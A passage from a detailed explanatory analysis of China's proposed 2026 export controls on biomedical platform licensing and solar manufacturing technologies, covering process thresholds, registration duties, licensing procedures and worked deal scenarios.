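- If an investor buys a small stake without special rights, control does not change.
- If the parent itself already owns the patents, no Chinese company has a patent to transfer. The remaining question is who controls the unpatented know-how in the Chinese laboratory.

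Officials may not apply the wording so literally. The Huxiu commentator predicts that they will treat technology as Chinese if the technology, team and data developed in China, wherever the company is registered. He calls this the "Manus effect", after an AI company that started in China and had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it. On this approach, the ban could cover the sale by the American fund and the parent that already owned its patents. The approach could also help some companies, because a transfer from a Chinese firm to an offshore holding company with the same Chinese controller would look like an internal reorganisation.

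This is one commentator's forecast. Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's answers include a test for offshore companies, and a buyer of a controlling stake would take a considerable risk by relying on a Cayman registration alone.

### Licences that are sales in substance

Wang told Zou that the greatest compliance risk is a contract that is "a licence in name but a transfer in substance" (名为许可、实为转让). She described a licence with the following features:

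- It is perpetual.
- The owner cannot revoke it.
- It is absolutely exclusive.
- The owner loses all right to use the technology itself and all rights in improvements to it.

She expects officials to examine such contracts closely when companies register them. She also counts a deal as a transfer of ownership if the Chinese side permanently gives up all power to dispose of the platform.

Her reasoning is based on an owner's powers to use a technology, stop others from using it, license it and sell it. A company that has permanently given all of these powers to a licensee may still be listed as the owner in the patent register, but it can no longer develop new drugs from the platform.

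Each term is much less revealing on its own. A drug company that plans to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on clinical trials will often want an exclusive, irrevocable licence. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, so a licence for the patent's full life can be nearly as valuable as a perpetual one. Janssen's rights outside Greater China are exclusive too, and nobody has suggested that Legend sold its platform.

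Even an ordinary product deal can include far-reaching terms of this kind. On 9 November 2026 JW Therapeutics, a Cayman-registered company, announced an agreement with Eureka Therapeutics in a Hong Kong stock exchange filing, *Very Substantial Disposal in Relation to a Licence and Assignment Agreement* (2026). A JW subsidiary agreed to transfer certain assets irrevocably to a Eureka company in Hong Kong. JW also agreed to grant that company a sublicensable licence that is exclusive even against JW and its affiliates. In return, JW would receive $10 million upfront and possibly more later.

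The agreement resembles what Wang described because the transfer is irrevocable and the owner cannot use its own technology. But the transferred assets include JW's rights under a licence to Eureka's own patents and know-how, so some of the technology is returning to the group it came from. JW's licence to Eureka is also limited to particular products, uses and territories. The filing does not indicate that the agreement transfers a platform covered by the draft. To classify a deal like this, officials would have to consider both what the rights cover and how strong they are.

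Whether an exclusive, perpetual and irrevocable licence to a whole platform counts as a banned transfer probably depends on what the Chinese company can still do with the platform. If the licence applies only outside China, and the company can keep using the platform at home and own its improvements, the licence exemption should apply because the company still has a working platform. If the licence is worldwide, covers every use and excludes even the Chinese company, the company has effectively sold the platform.

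A company could object that the spokesperson exempted platform licensing without any condition about exclusivity or duration. The ministries could answer that they announced easier treatment only for licensing that "does not involve a transfer of ownership". They have not defined such a transfer or published a decision on a comparable licence, so Wang's list is a lawyer's prediction of how they will apply the rule.

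She advises companies to keep the technology for each product separate. The contract should have its own technology list for a particular drug molecule or disease, limited to the customised processes, test methods and quality-control procedures that the deal requires. The company should also record what it hands over, limit who attends technical meetings and set written limits on what staff sent abroad may disclose. With these records, it could show that it had licensed one product and kept the rest of the platform. If a deal involves a core platform, Zhu also advises companies to settle whether they can keep using it for other products after the collaboration ends.

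A Chinese company and its foreign partner may improve a cell-processing method while they develop a drug together. If the contract gives the partner ownership of every improvement, the Chinese company could keep the original patents but gradually lose ownership of the version of the platform it uses. Wang therefore recommends that contracts strictly define "derivative technology", including new data and improvements. The exemption does not settle whether a promise to transfer future improvements is itself a transfer of ownership, so a company would be safer if it kept those improvements and licensed them to its partner.

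## Which solar technologies and machines are on the draft list?

Solar manufacturers turn silicon into panels in four stages. They refine it into polysilicon, grow the polysilicon into large crystals and slice these into wafers, make the wafers into cells, and assemble the cells into finished panels, called modules. The draft covers technology from the first three stages, but it covers module production only for panels that use perovskite or stack several light-absorbing layers.

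China's lead is largest in the first three stages. In 2025 it had 95.3% of world capacity for polysilicon, 96.4% for wafers and 90.3% for cells, compared with 76.2% for modules, according to the China Photovoltaic Industry Association (2026), in *Solar Technology Export Controls Are Not a Roadblock*.

The annex to Announcement No. 48 defines the 12 solar entries. News outlets and brokers have described them by process, and their descriptions fall into ten groups.

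| Stage | Technology | Proposed control | Reported threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | Engineering technology for large production lines | Licence | At least 30,000 tonnes a year |
| Polysilicon | Large-scale fluidised-bed production | Ban | No figure reported |
| Wafer | Very thin wafers | Ban | 70 micrometres or thinner |
| Wafer | Other advanced wafer technology | Licence | Size or process limits, no figures reported |
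| Cell | TOPCon cells | Licence | No figure reported |
| Cell | Heterojunction cells | Licence | For p-type cells, at least 23% efficiency under AM1.5 or 20.5% under AM0 |
| Cell | Back-contact cells | Licence | No figure reported |
| Cell | Edge passivation | Ban | No figure reported |
| Cell | Contacts that use less silver | Licence | No figure reported |
| Cell and module | Perovskite and tandem modules | Ban | No figure reported |

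Some rows have better support than others. The MOFCOM spokesperson named the 30,000-tonne lines and the perovskite and tandem modules. Eastmoney's *China Plans Export Controls on 12 Solar Technologies* (东方财富网, 2026), reprinted from The Paper, quotes the heterojunction threshold directly from the draft. ChinaTechNews.com's *Beyond Solar Panels* (2026) cites Reuters for the bans on selected thin-wafer and fluidised-bed technologies. The least certain details are the 70-micrometre limit, which comes only from a CFi.CN summary of brokers' research, and the ban on edge passivation, which comes only from an earlier CFi.CN summary.

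The accounts also seem to disagree about polysilicon and wafers. Yicai Global and *China proposes ban on exports of perovskite, tandem solar manufacturing technology* (Shaw, 2026) list both among the technologies that would need a licence, while Reuters reports bans on some of them. Both can be right if the draft has more than one entry for each stage, banning the most advanced process and requiring a licence for the rest. Eastmoney supports this explanation, stating that the draft applies graded controls to the two main ways of making polysilicon.

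The table probably has fewer than 12 rows because some rows combine several entries. Eastmoney, for example, reports bans on "several" perovskite and tandem technologies.

### Making polysilicon

Smelters make ordinary silicon from quartz, at a purity of about 99%. A solar cell needs silicon that is at least 99.9999% pure, because stray atoms trap the electric charges that the cell is meant to collect. Most factories reach this purity with the modified Siemens method:

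1. The factory turns powdered silicon into trichlorosilane, a compound of silicon, hydrogen and chlorine that boils at about 32 °C.
2. Tall distillation columns separate the trichlorosilane from compounds of boron, phosphorus and metals, which boil at other temperatures.
3. The purified vapour flows with hydrogen into a reactor containing thin silicon rods, which an electric current heats to about 1,100 °C.
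4. The vapour breaks down on the hot rods and leaves silicon behind. The rods thicken for several days.
5. Workers remove the rods and break them into chunks.

The reactor converts only part of the trichlorosilane into silicon. Much of the rest becomes silicon tetrachloride, a corrosive liquid, and a factory can produce ten or more kilograms of it for each kilogram of polysilicon. The "modified" method captures and reuses the exhaust.

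**Cold hydrogenation** is the main step in that recycling. The factory blows silicon tetrachloride and hydrogen through a bed of silicon powder at roughly 500 °C and high pressure, and the three react to form new trichlorosilane:

3 SiCl₄ + 2 H₂ + Si → 4 SiHCl₃

The process is "cold" only compared with an older one that ran at more than 1,000 °C and used much more electricity. Without recycling, a large factory would have to buy far more chlorine and dispose of huge amounts of hazardous waste.

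The **silane fluidised bed** replaces the hot rods with small silicon grains. The factory converts trichlorosilane into silane, a gas made of silicon and hydrogen, and blows it upwards through the grains fast enough to keep them moving like a boiling liquid. At 600–700 °C the silane breaks down and coats the grains with silicon. Grains that have grown heavy sink and leave at the bottom while new seed grains enter at the top, so the reactor can run continuously.

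This method uses less energy because the reactor is cooler and does not have to stop for each harvest. The grains also pour easily into the furnaces used in the next stage. They are hard to keep clean because they rub against each other and the reactor wall, and some silane turns into fine dust instead of coating the grains.

In the article that Eastmoney reprinted, Lü Jinbiao (吕锦标), an energy specialist at a Tsinghua-affiliated think tank, told The Paper that Chinese companies imported the modified Siemens method about 20 years ago, when one line produced a few thousand tonnes a year. Lü said one line can now produce 30,000 tonnes, and a single reactor can produce 800 tonnes, up from a few dozen. Lü counts 3.5 million tonnes of advanced capacity in China. Of that, 3 million tonnes use the Siemens method, and 500,000 tonnes use fluidised beds in lines of 20,000 tonnes each.

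A 30,000-tonne threshold matches the largest Siemens lines but would not cover any fluidised-bed line of the size Lü describes. To affect existing technology, the reported ban on "large-scale" fluidised-bed production must therefore use a lower threshold or a different kind of threshold.

Cold hydrogenation could come under either polysilicon entry, because both production methods depend on it and it also uses a fluidised bed. But none of the published accounts lists it as a separate technology, and the ban on fluidised-bed "polysilicon production" more naturally refers to the silane reactor, which makes the polysilicon itself. Lü says one Chinese cold hydrogenation unit can process more than 250,000 tonnes.

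In the same article, Yan Dazhou (严大洲), a chief scientist at the state mining group China Minmetals, says the controls affect only technology far ahead of the international average. That may be true by foreign standards, but 30,000 tonnes is the size of a modern Chinese line, so the threshold would cover equipment that Chinese suppliers already build in China.

The threshold is based on capacity, so a wasteful 30,000-tonne line would need a licence and an excellent 25,000-tonne line would not. Energy use was another possible measure. Siemens polysilicon production used an average of 6.8 kilograms of coal equivalent per kilogram in 2025, according to industry figures in OPIS's *China Tightens Energy Standards for Polysilicon, Wafers*. At that rate, a 30,000-tonne line would use the energy of 204,000 tonnes of standard coal each year. Unless the annex separately controls methods for reducing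 energy use per kilogram, a supplier could still sell them with a line below the threshold.

A buyer could also order several smaller lines, such as four of 25,000 tonnes, to build a 100,000-tonne factory in which no line reaches the threshold. The spokesperson referred to the capacity of a line, so the control would seem not to cover this factory. Officials might reply that four lines with shared distillation and recycling are a single line.

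### Pulling crystals and cutting wafers

Polysilicon consists of many small crystals, and charges are lost at the boundaries between them. Wafer makers therefore melt it in a quartz crucible at a little over 1,414 °C, dip in a small seed crystal and slowly pull the seed upwards while turning it. The silicon that freezes onto the seed continues the seed's crystal pattern. After many hours, this produces a single crystal several metres long.

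The manufacturer also adds a trace of another element to the melt. Phosphorus supplies extra electrons and makes n-type silicon, while boron or gallium creates a shortage of electrons and makes p-type silicon. Most new cells for use on the ground are n-type, so the draft's reference to p-type heterojunction cells is unusual.

Machines then trim the round crystal into a block and press it against a web of fast-moving, diamond-coated wire. The wire cuts thousands of wafers at once and grinds the silicon in its path into dust. Thinner wafers need less silicon, but they break more easily and let more infrared light pass through unused.

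Wafers for ground-based panels are now around 130 micrometres thick, a little thicker than office paper. A 70-micrometre wafer is about half as thick and can bend. If the figure on CFi.CN is correct, the ban would apply to a product that few factories make in volume and would not cover the cutting of ordinary wafers.

### How many panels can a 30,000-tonne line supply?

The answer depends on how much silicon a manufacturer uses for each watt of panel capacity. The following estimate uses typical round values, none of which comes from the draft:

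- The wafer is 130 micrometres thick, and the saw destroys another 55 micrometres for each wafer it cuts. Each wafer therefore uses a slice of crystal 185 micrometres thick.
- Silicon weighs 2.33 grams per cubic centimetre, so a square metre of that slice weighs about 431 grams.
- A square metre of cells with an efficiency of 25% produces 250 watts in the standard ground test. The silicon requirement is then 431 ÷ 250, or about 1.7 grams per watt.
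- Trimming, breakage and small losses in the panel add perhaps 15%, which brings the total to about 2 grams per watt.

At 2 grams per watt, a line that makes 30,000 tonnes a year could supply about 15 gigawatts of modules annually, or 25 million 600-watt panels. The output would be about 17 gigawatts at 1.8 grams per watt and 14 gigawatts at 2.2.

Eastmoney reports that Tesla and SpaceX have each set a goal of 100 gigawatts of solar manufacturing capacity. At 2 grams per watt, each company would need 200,000 tonnes of polysilicon a year, the output of almost seven lines at the threshold. A single line of that size could still supply a substantial national industry.

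A wafer 70 micrometres thick, with the same saw loss, uses 125 micrometres of crystal. By the same method, this cuts the polysilicon requirement by about a third, to roughly 1.35 grams per watt, so the same polysilicon line could supply 22 gigawatts. This assumes that the thinner cells are just as efficient and do not break more often, which is the hard part of the technology.

### The silicon cell technologies

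When light enters silicon, it frees electrons and leaves behind gaps called holes, which behave like positive charges. A cell has to separate the two and bring them to metal contacts before they meet again and cancel out. Much of the progress in solar cells has come from reducing this loss at the surfaces, which is called passivation. The three cell designs on the draft list passivate their surfaces in different ways.

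The rear of a **TOPCon** cell has a layer of silicon oxide one or two nanometres thick, covered by a layer of silicon with added phosphorus. Electrons can pass through the oxide but holes mostly cannot, so the metal collects current without touching the wafer. Manufacturers could adapt many of their older production lines to this design, which helped it spread quickly.

A **heterojunction** cell has thin layers of amorphous silicon, whose atoms have no regular pattern, on both sides of a crystalline wafer. These layers repair broken chemical bonds at the wafer's surface and help separate positive and negative charges. Factories deposit them at about 200 °C, a much lower temperature than in the furnaces used for TOPCon. The low temperature and the similar layers on both sides limit stress on the wafer, so the design suits thin wafers.

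A **back-contact** cell has all its metal contacts on the rear, where they cannot shade the front. The manufacturer has to place positive and negative contacts side by side in a fine pattern without letting them touch. A back-contact cell can also use the passivating layers of either of the other designs.

CFi.CN reports that the ministries would require a licence for all three but not ban them. The other two groups are processes that manufacturers can add to several designs.

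Edge passivation is a thin coating on the cut edges of solar cells that recovers some of the power lost through cutting. Panel makers usually cut cells into halves or smaller pieces, which reduces the current in each piece and so the energy lost as heat in the wiring. But each cut exposes an edge without a protective layer, where charges are lost. The coating's gain is small for one cell, and it seems odd for the ministries to ban this process while allowing licences for complete cell designs. The brokers' summary may have simplified a narrower entry.

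The silver-saving processes reduce the cost of a cell's contacts, the fine lines of printed silver paste that carry the current. Because silver is expensive, some companies use silver-coated copper particles instead, which conduct almost as well. The coating protects the copper from the air and keeps copper atoms out of the silicon, which they would seriously damage. This works best in heterojunction cells because their low processing temperature leaves the coating intact.

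The draft's heading covers the preparation of heterojunction crystalline silicon cells, but the one control point that Eastmoney quotes covers only p-type cells. As in the rest of the catalogue, the control point would determine what is restricted. Most heterojunction factories make n-type cells, so they could continue to buy Chinese technology without a licence unless the entry has another control point for n-type cells. In that case, the control would affect the ordinary panel industry. The summaries that describe heterojunction technology as restricted do not establish whether the entry has such a control point.

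The limit to p-type cells makes sense for satellites because p-type silicon usually keeps more of its performance than n-type silicon after high-energy particles in space knock its atoms out of place. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also links the heterojunction entry to space.

### Why are there two efficiency thresholds?

A cell's efficiency is the share of the light's power that it converts into electricity. Efficiency depends on the mix of colours in the light, so laboratories measure it using standard spectra.

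AM stands for "air mass", the amount of atmosphere that sunlight has crossed. AM1.5 represents sunlight that has crossed 1.5 times the depth of the atmosphere, as it does when the sun is about 48 degrees from directly overhead. Laboratories set its strength at 1,000 watts per square metre. AM0 represents sunlight that has crossed no atmosphere. Its strength at the Earth's distance from the sun is about 1,361 watts per square metre.

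The power of a cell is its efficiency multiplied by the strength of the light:

| Test | Strength of the light | Threshold | Power per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM1.5, on the ground | 1,000 W/m² | 23% | 230 W |
| AM0, in space | 1,361 W/m² | 20.5% | 279 W |

Sunlight is 36% stronger in space than on the ground, but silicon can use a smaller share of it. A cell at the space threshold therefore produces about 21% more power than one at the ground threshold, although its efficiency is lower.

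This is because silicon wastes much of the energy at both ends of the spectrum. Infrared light with a wavelength above about 1,100 nanometres does not carry enough energy to free an electron, so most of it passes through or becomes heat. Ultraviolet light carries more energy than necessary, and the surplus becomes heat. Ozone in the atmosphere absorbs much of the ultraviolet, and water vapour absorbs part of the infrared, so the sunlight that reaches the ground is weaker, but silicon can convert a larger share of it into electricity.

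A good silicon cell produces roughly a fifth more power under AM0 than under AM1.5, so the two thresholds probably describe the same quality of cell under different test light. The draft joins the thresholds with "or", so a cell needs to reach only one of them to be controlled. A supplier could not avoid the control by publishing only the AM0 result for a space cell or by testing it only under ground conditions.

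The 23% threshold is not very high. The best laboratory heterojunction cells have reached about 27%, though these are mostly n-type. The draft also refers to "maximum" conversion efficiency, which, read literally, means that a process averaging 22.6% would need a licence if its best cell reached 23%. The average matters more to a factory's revenue, but the best cell better indicates what the process can do.

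### Perovskite and tandem modules

Perovskites are a family of materials with the same crystal structure. The ones in solar cells usually contain lead and iodine or bromine. A layer less than one micrometre thick absorbs most visible light, while silicon needs a wafer more than a hundred times thicker. Manufacturers can deposit the material from a liquid or a vapour, at much lower temperatures than crystal pulling needs. They can also choose which colours it absorbs by changing the ingredients.

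That last property makes perovskite useful in tandem cells, which typically have a perovskite cell on top of a silicon cell. The perovskite absorbs blue and green light and converts it with less waste than silicon would, while red and infrared light passes through to the silicon. The theoretical efficiency limit for a cell made only of silicon is a little over 29%, but a cell with two well-matched layers could exceed 40%.

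Small laboratory cells are much easier to make than large modules. The perovskite layer must be evenly thick across the whole panel, because a single pinhole can cause a short circuit. Moisture, heat and strong light also break down the material, and a panel on the ground should last 25 years or more. Module production technology therefore includes solutions to the problems still holding back the industry: coating large areas, using a laser to divide the layer into connected cells, and sealing the panel.

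The ban may not cover all perovskite technology. Global Times reports that the ministries put perovskite technology on the prohibited list and mentions no limit. But Shaw refers to "selected high-efficiency" technologies, and *Beyond Solar Panels* also describes the banned processes as "selected". The spokesperson's statement that solar technology below the thresholds remains unrestricted supports the narrower description. If that description is right, a Chinese company could export an older perovskite process, but neither Shaw nor *Beyond Solar Panels* gives the efficiency at which the ban would begin.

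### When does the draft cover a machine?

Much of the knowledge in a solar factory is built into its equipment. A deposition machine for heterojunction cells, for example, is the result of years of work on spreading gas evenly over a wafer, and its software stores the temperatures, pressures and times for each layer. Chen Gang (陈刚), chairman of the cell maker Aiko, wrote in *Making the Earth Cleaner and the Industry Healthier* (2026) that advanced machines often carry complex underlying processes. A buyer of the machine may be able to copy much of the process without a separate patent licence or manual.

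This is why MOFCOM's announcement includes "key and core equipment". The MOFCOM spokesperson said the draft names a small number of machines and covers them only when they carry technology that meets a control threshold. Other solar equipment is "in principle" outside the rules.

Suppliers can therefore freely export a listed machine that carries less advanced technology. They can also freely export a machine that the draft does not name, even if the buyer uses it in a very advanced factory. However, the exemption for an unlisted machine should not cover a controlled process supplied with it. If engineers load the settings for a banned perovskite process onto an ordinary coating machine, they have still transferred the process.

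The draft also covers knowledge of how to build some of the machines. Eastmoney reports that the heterojunction, perovskite and tandem entries include "equipment manufacturing technology". A Chinese equipment maker could therefore need a licence to give its drawings to a foreign machine builder, or be barred from doing so, even if it shipped no machines.

Tan Youru (谭佑儒), a solar analyst at BloombergNEF, told The Paper that foreign manufacturers could still buy machines slightly behind the best Chinese ones. Such machines can be good enough for a competitive factory. But a machine just below a threshold may differ from one just above it only in its settings.

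Suppose a Chinese supplier sells a listed deposition machine to a foreign factory that makes p-type heterojunction cells. At delivery, the factory's best cell is 22.6% efficient. Six months later, its engineers have adjusted the gas mixture and layer thickness, and the best cell made with the same machine reaches 23.2%, which is now above the threshold.

If officials judge the machine by its performance at delivery, the supplier did nothing wrong. The spokesperson's wording supports this view, since it refers to machines that carry technology which has reached the threshold. The later improvement would then be a separate question. If the supplier's engineers provided the new settings, they exported technology from China, and the spokesperson explicitly listed improving and upgrading production lines among the activities that need a licence. If the customer found the settings without help,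 nobody in China transferred them.

Suppliers could easily abuse this approach by delivering a machine with deliberately poor settings and leaving the customer to correct them. Officials could prevent that by judging the machine on what it can do, and the word "maximum" in the heterojunction threshold gives them some support for doing so.

But a test based on capability could cover far too much. A modern line for n-type heterojunction cells can produce cells with more than 23% efficiency, and a factory might be able to adapt it to p-type wafers. If that possibility were enough to bring the line under control, limiting the rule to p-type cells would have little effect. Wafer saws raise the same problem, because a factory can change the wire spacing to cut thinner wafers, although many of the wafers may break.

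Efficiency is also a property of the finished cell, and every machine in the factory affects it. The same deposition machine could produce 22% efficient cells from poor wafers and 24% efficient cells from good ones. A company that supplies only this machine may not know which wafers its customer will buy or how well the other machines will work. Capacity is easier to judge because a polysilicon line has a design output, but operators can often exceed it. A line designed for 28,000 tonnes might produce 31,000 after a few years of improvements.

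A workable rule would depend on what the supplier designed, tested or promised. A machine would count as carrying the controlled technology out of China if the supplier's own trials had reached 23% efficiency with p-type wafers or its contract guaranteed that result, but not if the customer reached 23% later through its own research. This is an inference from the rule's purpose, as the spokesperson did not explain who would measure the efficiency, with which wafers, or at what point in the sale.

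## What must exporters do before and after the list is final?

Since 16 October 2026, exporters have had to register any export of the 40 technologies with MOFCOM in advance. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

Until that date, the proposed bans and licence requirements have no legal force, so a company may still sell a cell therapy platform or a perovskite module process to a foreign buyer if it registers first. Registered exporters must still comply with the catalogue already in force. For example, a laboratory already needs a licence to export a hazardous strain on its restricted list.

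### Which exports must a company register?

In MOFCOM's announcement, the ministries name four cases:

1. A company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by assigning a patent.
2. A company licenses technology in China for use abroad.
3. A foreign entity becomes the owner or actual controller of technology in China.
4. MOFCOM requires registration in some other case, by notice or similar means.

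The second case has no exception for licences that the final rules would exempt. A company that licenses an siRNA platform to a foreign partner must register now, even though the same deal would be outside the controls once the list is final. The announcement also sets no minimum value and makes no exception for transfers within a corporate group. Contract research may be different, because a Chinese laboratory that uses its own platform for a foreign client and sends back only results neither transfers the platform nor licenses anyone to use it abroad.

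The third case covers company takeovers. Ting Peng, a trade compliance partner at the BZW law firm, said the duty reaches beyond traditional technology transfers, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). It could affect cross-border investments and corporate deals, particularly in biopharmaceuticals. The announcement places the duty on the "technology exporter", a term that fits takeovers poorly because the shareholders sell their shares, while the company that owns the technology may not sign anything. The ministries have not explained whether the shareholders or the company should register.

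Selling a machine does not clearly fit any of the first three cases, since the buyer gets equipment rather than a patent or a licence. The MOFCOM spokesperson clarified this for solar, telling reporters that companies must register every export of the key and core equipment within the catalogue's scope, according to a CCTV News report carried by the Phoenix news site (凤凰网). Exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is covered, though they can consult the two ministries.

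The duty also applies to exports that companies had started but not finished by 16 October, as Leonhard Xu, a consultant at Sinolytics in Berlin, pointed out in his comments on the announcement. This is easy to apply to a patent sale that the parties had signed but not carried out, but harder to apply to a ten-year licence. If the Chinese company is still sending technical documents or training the licensee's staff, the export is plainly unfinished. If it handed over everything years ago and now only collects royalties, it could reasonably argue that the export is complete, but the announcement does not define when an export is complete.

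Exporters register online, using a form in Annex 2. The main items are:

- basic information about the exporter and the recipient
- the destination country or region
- the technology and its intended use
- the expected value of the export

A company can enter several technologies on one form if it exports them to the same recipient at the same time. Otherwise it should normally complete a separate form for each export. The expected value of a drug licence may be difficult to state, because most of the headline price often depends on trial results and future sales.

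### Can registration delay or stop an export?

The announcement requires exporters to register but not to get approval. It sets no criteria for refusing a registration, no waiting period and no deadline for officials to respond. Under this wording, a company can export once it has registered.

The first reported cases fit this reading. On 22 October, an account affiliated with Chinese state television reported that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Registration therefore took them at most six days. The article calls the result an "approval", but the announcement does not make registration an approval. The two cases are also weak evidence of how officials would treat the sale of a whole drug platform,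 because both companies are well known and state media chose to publicise their success.

Registration could still delay a deal. The company must finish it before exporting, so an official who asks for more information, or disputes the description of the technology, can hold up the transfer. The spokesperson said the measure is meant to gauge demand for these exports, improve administration and guard against "potential export risks". The last purpose suggests that officials will scrutinise registrations as well as record them. Wang Han, the Huiye lawyer, expects them to look closely at licences that resemble sales.

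Officials may also have other ways to stop a registered deal. The spokesperson cited Articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law as the basis for registration, and Article 20 is also the basis for the catalogue. Before the legislature revised the law in December 2025, the second paragraph of the article on the catalogue let MOFCOM, with the State Council's approval, temporarily restrict or ban exports of a technology that was not yet listed. If the revised article keeps that power, MOFCOM could block exports of a particular technology before the catalogue is final, but it would have to make a separate decision to do so.

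Takeovers also face a security review of foreign investment. Rong (荣, 2026), in *No Escape, China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, recounts how the government stopped Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus. The office that conducts these reviews prohibited the deal in April 2026 and told the parties to undo it, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. Pre-export registration did not yet exist. A biotech company that registers a change of control gives MOFCOM early notice of the deal, but registration does not protect it from a security review.

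The announcement specifies no penalty for failing to register. The penalties in the technology regulations for illegal exports apply to technologies in the catalogue, and the 40 technologies have not yet been added to it. An exporter that does not register would still take a risk, because it may later need a licence from the same ministry to finish the contract.

### How does a company get an export licence?

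The catalogue does not describe how officials review exports of restricted technology, as CSET notes in its translation. The procedure is in the Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export and in the two ministries' 2009 *Measures for the Administration of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*. It has two rounds, one before the contract and one after:

1. The exporter applies to the commerce department of its province.
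2. Commerce officials carry out a trade review and science officials a technical review. They have 30 working days to decide.
3. If they approve, the exporter receives a letter of intent, which is valid for three years.
4. The exporter negotiates and signs the contract. It then submits the contract with the letter of intent, a list of the technical materials it will export and proof of the parties' legal status.
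5. Officials check that the contract is genuine and decide within 15 working days whether to issue the licence. The contract takes effect on the day they issue it.

In the trade review, officials check whether the export fits China's trade and industrial policies and its international commitments. In the technical review, they consider national security, but also whether the export fits science policy and would help China sell large equipment and high-technology products. They can therefore refuse a licence for economic reasons even if the technology has no military use. The last criterion can also help an applicant, since a solar supplier could argue that licensing its process will bring orders for Chinese machines.

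The two reviews can take up to 45 working days, or nine weeks if there are no public holidays, plus the time needed for negotiations. The order of the steps may cause more trouble than their length. Under the 2009 measures, an exporter may not hold substantive negotiations or make any legally binding commitment before it has the letter of intent. A drug company usually talks to several possible partners and settles the price late. If the ordinary procedure requires it to disclose its plans early, it will want to know how much it can discuss before the talks count as "substantive".

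The licence covers the contract that officials reviewed. If the parties change its main terms, the exporter has to apply again.

A company that exports prohibited technology, or restricted technology without a licence, can receive a warning, forfeit its illegal gains and be fined one to five times that amount. A company that gained 20 million yuan would forfeit that sum and could owe a further 20 to 100 million. The ministry can also revoke the company's permission to engage in foreign trade. The maximum fine for exporting beyond the scope of a licence is three times the gains. Serious cases can lead to prosecution for smuggling, illegal business operations or leaking state secrets.

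### What is different about an automatic licence?

In China's trade in goods, officials issue an automatic licence to anyone who applies correctly, mainly to monitor shipments. The technology regulations provide only for a full licence or, for technology outside the catalogue, registration of the contract. The draft would therefore introduce a new procedure, and the ministries have not published its steps.

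| Procedure | Technology | When the exporter acts | What officials decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract registration | Not in the catalogue | After signing | Nothing of substance; they issue a certificate within three working days |
| Pre-export registration | The 40 proposed technologies, until the final list takes effect | Before export | No power of refusal in the announcement |
| Ordinary licence | Restricted | Before negotiating, and again after signing | Whether to allow the export |
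| Automatic licence | Restricted, in the situations the final list names | Before export | Probably only whether the deal qualifies |

The spokesperson promised near-immediate exports for AI, which would be hard to achieve with a 30-day review and a letter of intent, so the ministries presumably intend to drop both. Companies would still need a licence, even if it were granted automatically. Under the current wording of the regulations, a company that exported restricted technology without one would face the same penalties as a company that skipped the ordinary procedure.

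The spokesperson offered automatic licences for several kinds of AI and biomedical exports but mentioned none in the answer on solar. Unless the final list adds an exemption, a solar supplier will need an ordinary licence for every restricted technology it exports.

### Why can installing a solar line require a licence?

When a new solar cell production line arrives, the supplier's engineers spend weeks aligning the machines, loading the settings for each step, running test wafers and adjusting the process until the line reaches the promised output and efficiency. They also train the customer's staff. The customer gets much of the supplier's know-how during these weeks, after the machines have cleared customs.

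The spokesperson said one reason for the solar rules is that key solar technology is often exported when a company exports, installs, commissions, improves or upgrades a production line. A company that does any of this must apply for a technology export licence "as required". This duty should apply only where the work transfers a listed technology, because the spokesperson had just said that technology below the thresholds stays free to export, although the statement read alone could cover every solar line that Chinese engineers install abroad. If the technology is prohibited, the company cannot get a licence and its engineers could not do the work.

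MOFCOM wrote a similar rule in its 2025 decision on rare-earth technology, which it suspended in November 2025, initially for a year. That decision has one control code for the technology itself and another for assembling, commissioning, maintaining, repairing and upgrading production lines. It also covers drawings, process settings, machine programs and simulation data. Unlike the rare-earth decision, the spokesperson's list for solar doesn't include maintenance or repair. A technician who replaces a worn pump in a foreign solar factory probably needs no licence, but one who installs better process settings during the same visit probably does.

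The spokesperson also said that solar exporters must use the licence to complete customs, banking, foreign-exchange and tax procedures. Each office sees a different part of the deal:

- **Customs** sees the machines. In April 2026 it added two fields to the export declaration that exporters must complete in certain cases: an identification code for prohibited, restricted or controlled items, and further details about them. The Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre (2026) described the change in its *Weekly Report on Trade Measures and Legal Services*.
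- **Banks and the foreign-exchange authorities** see the customer's payments, including fees for engineers' time or for software that the supplier sends electronically.
- **The tax office** sees the supplier's claims for export refunds or other tax relief.

The payment checks matter most for services, because customs officers cannot inspect technical knowledge. A supplier that emailed a new process recipe would have nothing to declare at the border, but its bank could ask for the licence before processing the customer's payment.

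### A half-delivered solar line

Suppose a Chinese equipment maker signed a contract in June 2026 to supply a heterojunction line to a factory abroad for 400 million yuan. The line will make p-type cells, and the contract guarantees an efficiency above the draft's threshold. The customer owes the last 30% of the price, 120 million yuan, when the line passes its acceptance test. The equipment maker shipped half the machines in September 2026.

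Until the list is final, the supplier needs no licence under the new entries, but it must register the export before continuing because the export had begun but was not complete on 16 October. It reports the customer, the country, the technology and its use, and the expected value. One form should be enough, as there is one recipient and one project. Once the supplier has registered, it can ship the remaining machines and send its engineers.

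Suppose the final list takes effect on 1 July 2027, when all the machines have arrived but the engineers are still commissioning the line. Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's answers include a transition rule for existing contracts. The ministries might exempt contracts that companies registered in time. But they treated half-finished exports as continuing exports for registration, and if they do the same for licences, the engineers would have to stop transferring the process until the supplier got a licence.

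If the supplier applied on 1 July and officials used all the time allowed, it would get the letter of intent on 12 August. If it submitted the contract that day, it would get the licence on 2 September. The procedure is also meant for exporters that have not yet signed a contract, but this supplier signed a year earlier. Officials could accept the old contract in the second round or ask the parties to amend it. The supplier might not be able to apply in advance, because the July 2025 revision took effect on the day the ministries published it.

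If officials refused the licence, the customer would own machines that did not yet make the promised cells, and the supplier could not earn the final 120 million yuan. The parties can reduce that risk now by agreeing who bears the cost of a delay or refusal, and by linking more of the price to deliveries than to the acceptance test. They could also try to finish commissioning before the final list is published.

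The supplier of a production line for perovskite modules would be in a worse position if the ban covered the line's process. It could register and continue until the list took effect, but after that it could not apply for a licence to finish the work. Its registration would prove only that it had reported the export.

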